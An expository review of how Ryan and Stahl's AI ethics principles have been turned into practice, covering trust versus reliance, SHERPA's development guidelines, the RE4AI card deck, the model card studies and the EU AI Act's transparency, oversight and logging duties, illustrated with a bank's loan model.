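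Two documents available to Ryan and Stahl already contained the beginnings of such a mechanism. The first was the expert group's passage on trade-offs, which they quote as though it were about disagreement among advisers. The second was the 2019 SHERPA report that Ryan wrote with Brey, Lundgren and colleagues. It requires organisations to balance explainability against performance according to context, and suggests that accuracy may matter more in health care and explainability more in policing. Neither document would settle whether the bank should record ethnicity, but the expert group's procedure would at least require the bank to set out the choice, give its reasons and take responsibility for the result.

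### Trust and reliance

For trust, one of the eleven principles, Ryan supplied some of the philosophical analysis that the joint paper calls for. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020), published a day after the joint paper, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan mainly criticises the EU expert group, which wants the technology itself to be trustworthy as well as the people and organisations behind it.

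Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On all three, a person who trusts someone to do something has confidence in them, believes them competent and is vulnerable to what they do. The rational account requires nothing more, since it treats trust as a prediction based on the evidence. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan argues that this standard amounts only to reliance. For example, female staff can rely on a sexist employer who treats them well purely for fear of legal sanctions, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

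The other two accounts add a motive. On the affective account, the trusted person acts out of goodwill and is moved by someone counting on them. AI has no feelings, so it cannot be moved in this way. On the normative account, the trusted person is committed to doing what they ought to do and deserves blame for failing. AI does not meet this account either, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. Ryan distinguishes disappointment from betrayal. People who rely on a lift may be disappointed when it breaks, but they have not been betrayed by it.

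Ryan argues that calling a system trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who made it and use it. If the loan model wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant has a complaint against the bank or its supplier, however independently the model works.

The joint paper's entry on trust mostly fits this view. Ryan and Stahl write that organisations should prove that they are trustworthy and that their technologies are reliable, which is the distinction Ryan makes. Most of the other demands there are also about trust in organisations. But when they introduce the principle, they mention without objection that the expert group built its guidelines around trust. That is consistent with mapping the guidelines, but a reader of the joint paper would not learn that Ryan thinks the idea of trustworthy AI is mistaken.

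The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, agreed with Ryan and called the idea "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023). Zanotti and colleagues disagree, and argue that trust in AI and trust between people are two separate notions with a common core. In their sense, AI can be trustworthy without goodwill, but its trustworthiness depends on the ethical side of how people design and use it, which reliability alone does not capture. For example, a loan model might predict repayment very accurately from data that applicants never agreed to share. The bank could rely on the model's predictions, but the model would not deserve anyone's trust.

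This reply keeps the phrase "trustworthy AI" by giving it a new meaning, and Ryan could accept most of it while preferring another word. The bank would still need to know which values its model should respect, and on either view people have to answer for them. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the word "trust" leads customers to blame the software and excuse the company, which depends on how customers behave.

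## Can developers and organisations act on the list?

Near the end of their paper, Ryan and Stahl concede that knowing one should do X is "not helpful" to someone who doesn't know how to do X. They want somebody to match the many existing tools for AI ethics to the demands in the guidelines. They also want the guidance included in technical standards, company governance and law, because they doubt that "long, wordy and difficult to digest" documents will have much effect if they remain aspirations. Researchers and lawmakers have since tried most of this, and SHERPA, the project that funded the paper, had already begun this work.

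### Turning values into steps

SHERPA wrote guidelines of its own for developers, with Ryan among the four main authors and Stahl as a contributor. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues, in *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems*, sort ethical guidance into four levels, from abstract values down to particular actions. Demands from Ryan and Stahl's list can be found at every level:

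| Level | What it contains | A demand from the list |
|---|---|---|
| High-level | General values | Develop AI for the common good (Future of Life Institute) |
| Intermediate | Conditions that a system must meet | Use data that represent the target population (EU expert group) |
| Operational | Guidance tied to a particular practice | Test security before the system goes into use (Algo.Rules) |
| Specific operational | Particular actions | Remove identifying details from stored data (Ontario's privacy commissioner) |

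Most of the list seems to belong on the second level. A typical demand names a condition, such as unbiased data, but not the stage of the work or the person responsible for meeting it. The demands from Algo.Rules often reach the third level because they mention a stage. Very few reach the fourth, and even with the one in the table, the bank must still work out which details identify a loan applicant.

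Brey and colleagues start from seven requirements, which they adapt from the European Commission's expert group:

- people's freedom, dignity and control over their own decisions
- safety, security and accuracy
- privacy and the handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of bias
- the wellbeing of people, society and the environment
- accountability

They then attach these to the phases of CRISP-DM, a widely used process for running data projects. A team first settles what the business wants, then examines the data, prepares it, builds a model, evaluates the model and puts it into use.

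In the first phase, the team tests the business aim against all seven requirements and carries on if they are compatible. If they conflict, the team changes the aim, or ends the project when no change would help. Suppose the bank wants its model to pick out applicants who would accept a higher interest rate than their risk justifies. The team might find that unfair and keep only the prediction of repayment. If the team can't tell whether the aim is acceptable, Brey and colleagues let it proceed cautiously and keep watching. This is a rather large loophole, since a busy team could put almost any project in that category.

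The same test recurs in every later phase. In the last phase, the supplier has to tell the bank about the model's limitations and make sure the system has what it needs for human oversight, audits and redress.

Brey and colleagues mainly add timing to Ryan and Stahl's list. Both documents include, in nearly the same words, the demand that a failing system should shut down safely or go into a safe mode. Brey and colleagues assign it to three phases of the project, so that somebody has to think about it before the model is finished, but they don't explain how to build a safe mode. Another of their requirements is to ensure "the accuracy, reliability, and effectiveness of the system", which anyone building a loan model would be trying to do anyway. They call their guidelines operational, meaning ready for use, but add that this holds for managers and ethics officers. Developers would first need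 training and clearly assigned roles.

SHERPA's work then reached people who apply for EU research money. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) state in a project report that it feeds into the Commission's guidance on ethics review for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. That guidance, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), came out in November 2021. Dainow and Brey credit the expert group, SHERPA and a related project called SIENNA, rather than Ryan and Stahl's paper, and they list Stahl among the reviewers. Its six principles resemble the expert group's seven requirements much more than the paper's eleven headings.

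Applicants do not have to follow the guidance, and a disclaimer states that it is not official EU guidance, but it is still more usable than the list. Dainow and Brey print "MUST" in capitals for some requirements and use "should" for others, so readers can see which are meant to be strict. They also adjust the requirements to the system. For example, a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in a form people can read, whereas a system that manages appointments needs less transparency because it affects people less. That example is more useful to the bank than the four separate headings that Ryan and Stahl devote to explaining and understanding AI.

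Some of the advice comes from watching projects go wrong. Error logs may contain the personal data that the program was handling when it failed. A label reading "chatbot" doesn't help a customer who doesn't know the word. Developers who correct a biased dataset now also have to record that they did it and how. Dainow and Brey admit that a suitable tool may not be readily available for some requirements, and tell developers to search rigorously.

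### Matching tools to principles

In *Guide for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Requirements Elicitation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Pinheiro de Azevedo and colleagues in Brasília (2022) tried to match tools to Ryan and Stahl's eleven principles. They chose these principles because they knew of no more comprehensive compilation. Their guide, RE4AI, is a website with a deck of 26 cards. Twenty-four cards cover the principles, one is for identifying who will be affected by the system, and one is for evaluating the system at intervals after it goes into use.

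A software team picks the relevant cards at a planning meeting, reads them aloud and discusses the questions on them. It then writes its answers as "user stories", short statements of what someone needs from the system, and adds them to its list of work. The bank's team might write that a refused applicant needs to see the main reasons for the refusal so they can correct any mistakes.

The cards draw less on Ryan and Stahl than this suggests. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues adapted the explanations, questions and illustrations from ECCOLA, an earlier deck of 21 cards, and used Ryan and Stahl's principles and constituent issues to sort them. So RE4AI tests the headings more than the demands under them. Even the headings caused problems, and the group wondered how anyone would write requirements for solidarity or dignity.

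They began with 21 tools they had found in an earlier study. They discarded three, set seven aside as background reading and kept 11. Seven of the 11 help with justice and fairness and six with transparency, with some overlap. One tool covers non-maleficence, responsibility and sustainability, and no other tool covers any of these three. The remaining six principles (privacy, beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, dignity and solidarity) have no tool.

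The gap for solidarity is hardly surprising, since it is hard to imagine what the software would do. The gap for privacy is odder, because programs for encrypting and anonymising data have long existed. It probably reflects the 21 tools the group started with more than the state of the field.

The group then asked computing students at a university in Brasília to use the guide and fill in a questionnaire. They received 89 responses and discarded 49 as incomplete. Of the remaining 40 students, 30 (75%) agreed that answering the questions on the cards can help draw up ethical requirements, and one disagreed. Thirty also said they would use the guide for this purpose. Thirty-six had not known any of the suggested tools.

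Several students found the guide too long. One wanted a checklist for daily work, and another wanted a shorter version for projects with one or two people. A third asked for the principles to be ranked by priority, for companies without the time or money to consider them all.

The survey records whether students liked the guide. It can't show whether the requirements they wrote were any good, whether they would have thought of the same ones without the cards, or whether a system built from them would treat people better. More than half of those who responded did not finish, and they may have been less enthusiastic. Students also have no customer waiting for the product. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues accept that they cannot generalise from the result and planned a focus group with professionals. A stronger test would give the cards to only some teams and have outsiders compare the resulting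 systems without knowing which teams had used them.

### Do guidelines change what developers do?

One well-known experiment did have a comparison group, though it tested a general code of ethics rather than an AI guideline. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in several ethically difficult situations at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. This had no observable effect on their answers.

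The result suggests that publishing a code is not enough. It is weaker evidence about guidance like SHERPA's, which a manager would build into the stages of a project, because the participants only read a code and answered questions about imaginary cases.

More recent evidence comes from model cards, documents in which developers describe what an AI model is for, how it was trained and what its limits are. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for these cards, using 26 guidelines (including Ryan and Stahl's paper), three documentation templates and existing research on model cards. They then checked ten cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Five came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five from the models attracting the most attention on the site in early 2025.

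The number of requirements covered falls at each step from theory to practice. The European Commission's self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI covers 34 of the 43, and the original model card template covers 20. The five praised cards together cover 13, the five popular ones 11, and all ten 15. These group figures are generous, since a requirement counts as covered if even one card in the group mentions it.

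Every card gave information about the quality of the training or testing and pointed to further documentation. None explained how users could understand the model's predictions, although 21 of the 26 guidelines recommend this. None covered how people would learn they were dealing with AI, or how a human could overrule it. The cards also didn't mention trade-offs between competing aims, such as accuracy and fairness. Some developers warned of possible bias but gave no details of how they had looked for it.

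If the bank built the assistant on its chat page from one of these models, it would learn from the card how well the model had performed in tests, but it would have to find out for itself about most of the issues in the guidelines.

Ten cards are a small sample, and all of them describe models that developers share openly. A developer may also have checked for bias and recorded it only in a linked document, or not at all. Some of the missing items are arguably not the model developer's job. The bank runs the chat page and can put a notice on it, while the developer of a general language model may never hear of the bank. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers lack either guidance or motivation, and that they may see the cards as marketing, but did not interview any developers. The study therefore shows a wide gap between the guidelines and the documentation but does not establish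 the reasons for it.

The paper by Puhlfürß and colleagues also gives some indication of whether Ryan and Stahl's list, which stops in 2019, is out of date. Puhlfürß and colleagues searched for papers published up to September 2024, nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT. Their main themes are reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence, which cover subjects such as privacy, fairness, liability, consent and the environment. Nearly all of this would fit within Ryan and Stahl's eleven principles, though Puhlfürß and colleagues give more prominence to accuracy and reliability and have no heading for dignity or solidarity.

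This is weak evidence of continuity, because the sample includes both Ryan and Stahl's paper and the review by Jobin and colleagues on which they based it. One newer concern, licensing, came mostly from practice. Developers who release models often state in a licence what others may do with them, but the guidelines rarely discuss such terms.

### Three demands in EU law

A law can bind companies that would ignore a guideline. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the bank's model is the kind of system lawmakers meant to regulate.

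Three demands on Ryan and Stahl's list have close counterparts in the Act: telling people they are dealing with AI, human oversight, and record-keeping. This does not show that the paper influenced the law, because lawmakers could find the same demands in the sources Ryan and Stahl used. A British research council had asked for the first in 2011, and the expert group wrote its guidelines partly to inform legislation.

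The duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the amendments made that summer did not generally postpone the transparency duties. As an exception, certain providers with content-generating AI systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet one of the transparency rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

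The Act is more precise than the list about who must do what. Ryan and Stahl write that it should be clear to end users that they are interacting with AI, but do not say who should ensure this. The Act makes it the responsibility of the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, unless the fact is obvious. If the bank buys its chat assistant, the supplier must therefore design it so that customers know they are talking to AI.

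Under the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the systems must automatically log events while they run. The matching demands in Ryan and Stahl's list come from the Internet Society and IEEE. For the bank, this would mean having staff who understand the loan model well enough to overrule it, and a log that helps them trace what went wrong.

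Neither duty applies to the bank yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules weeks before they were due to start. The rules for credit scoring and other listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The content of the oversight duty has not changed, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions of this kind by the bank.

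One reason for the delay is the problem that Ryan and Stahl had pointed out. The Act sets out the duties, but companies were supposed to learn how to fulfil them from technical standards, which were not ready. The Commission had requested the standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August.

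Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. The bank and its supplier have until December 2027 to set up oversight and logging for the loan model, and may have to start before there is an official standard for either.
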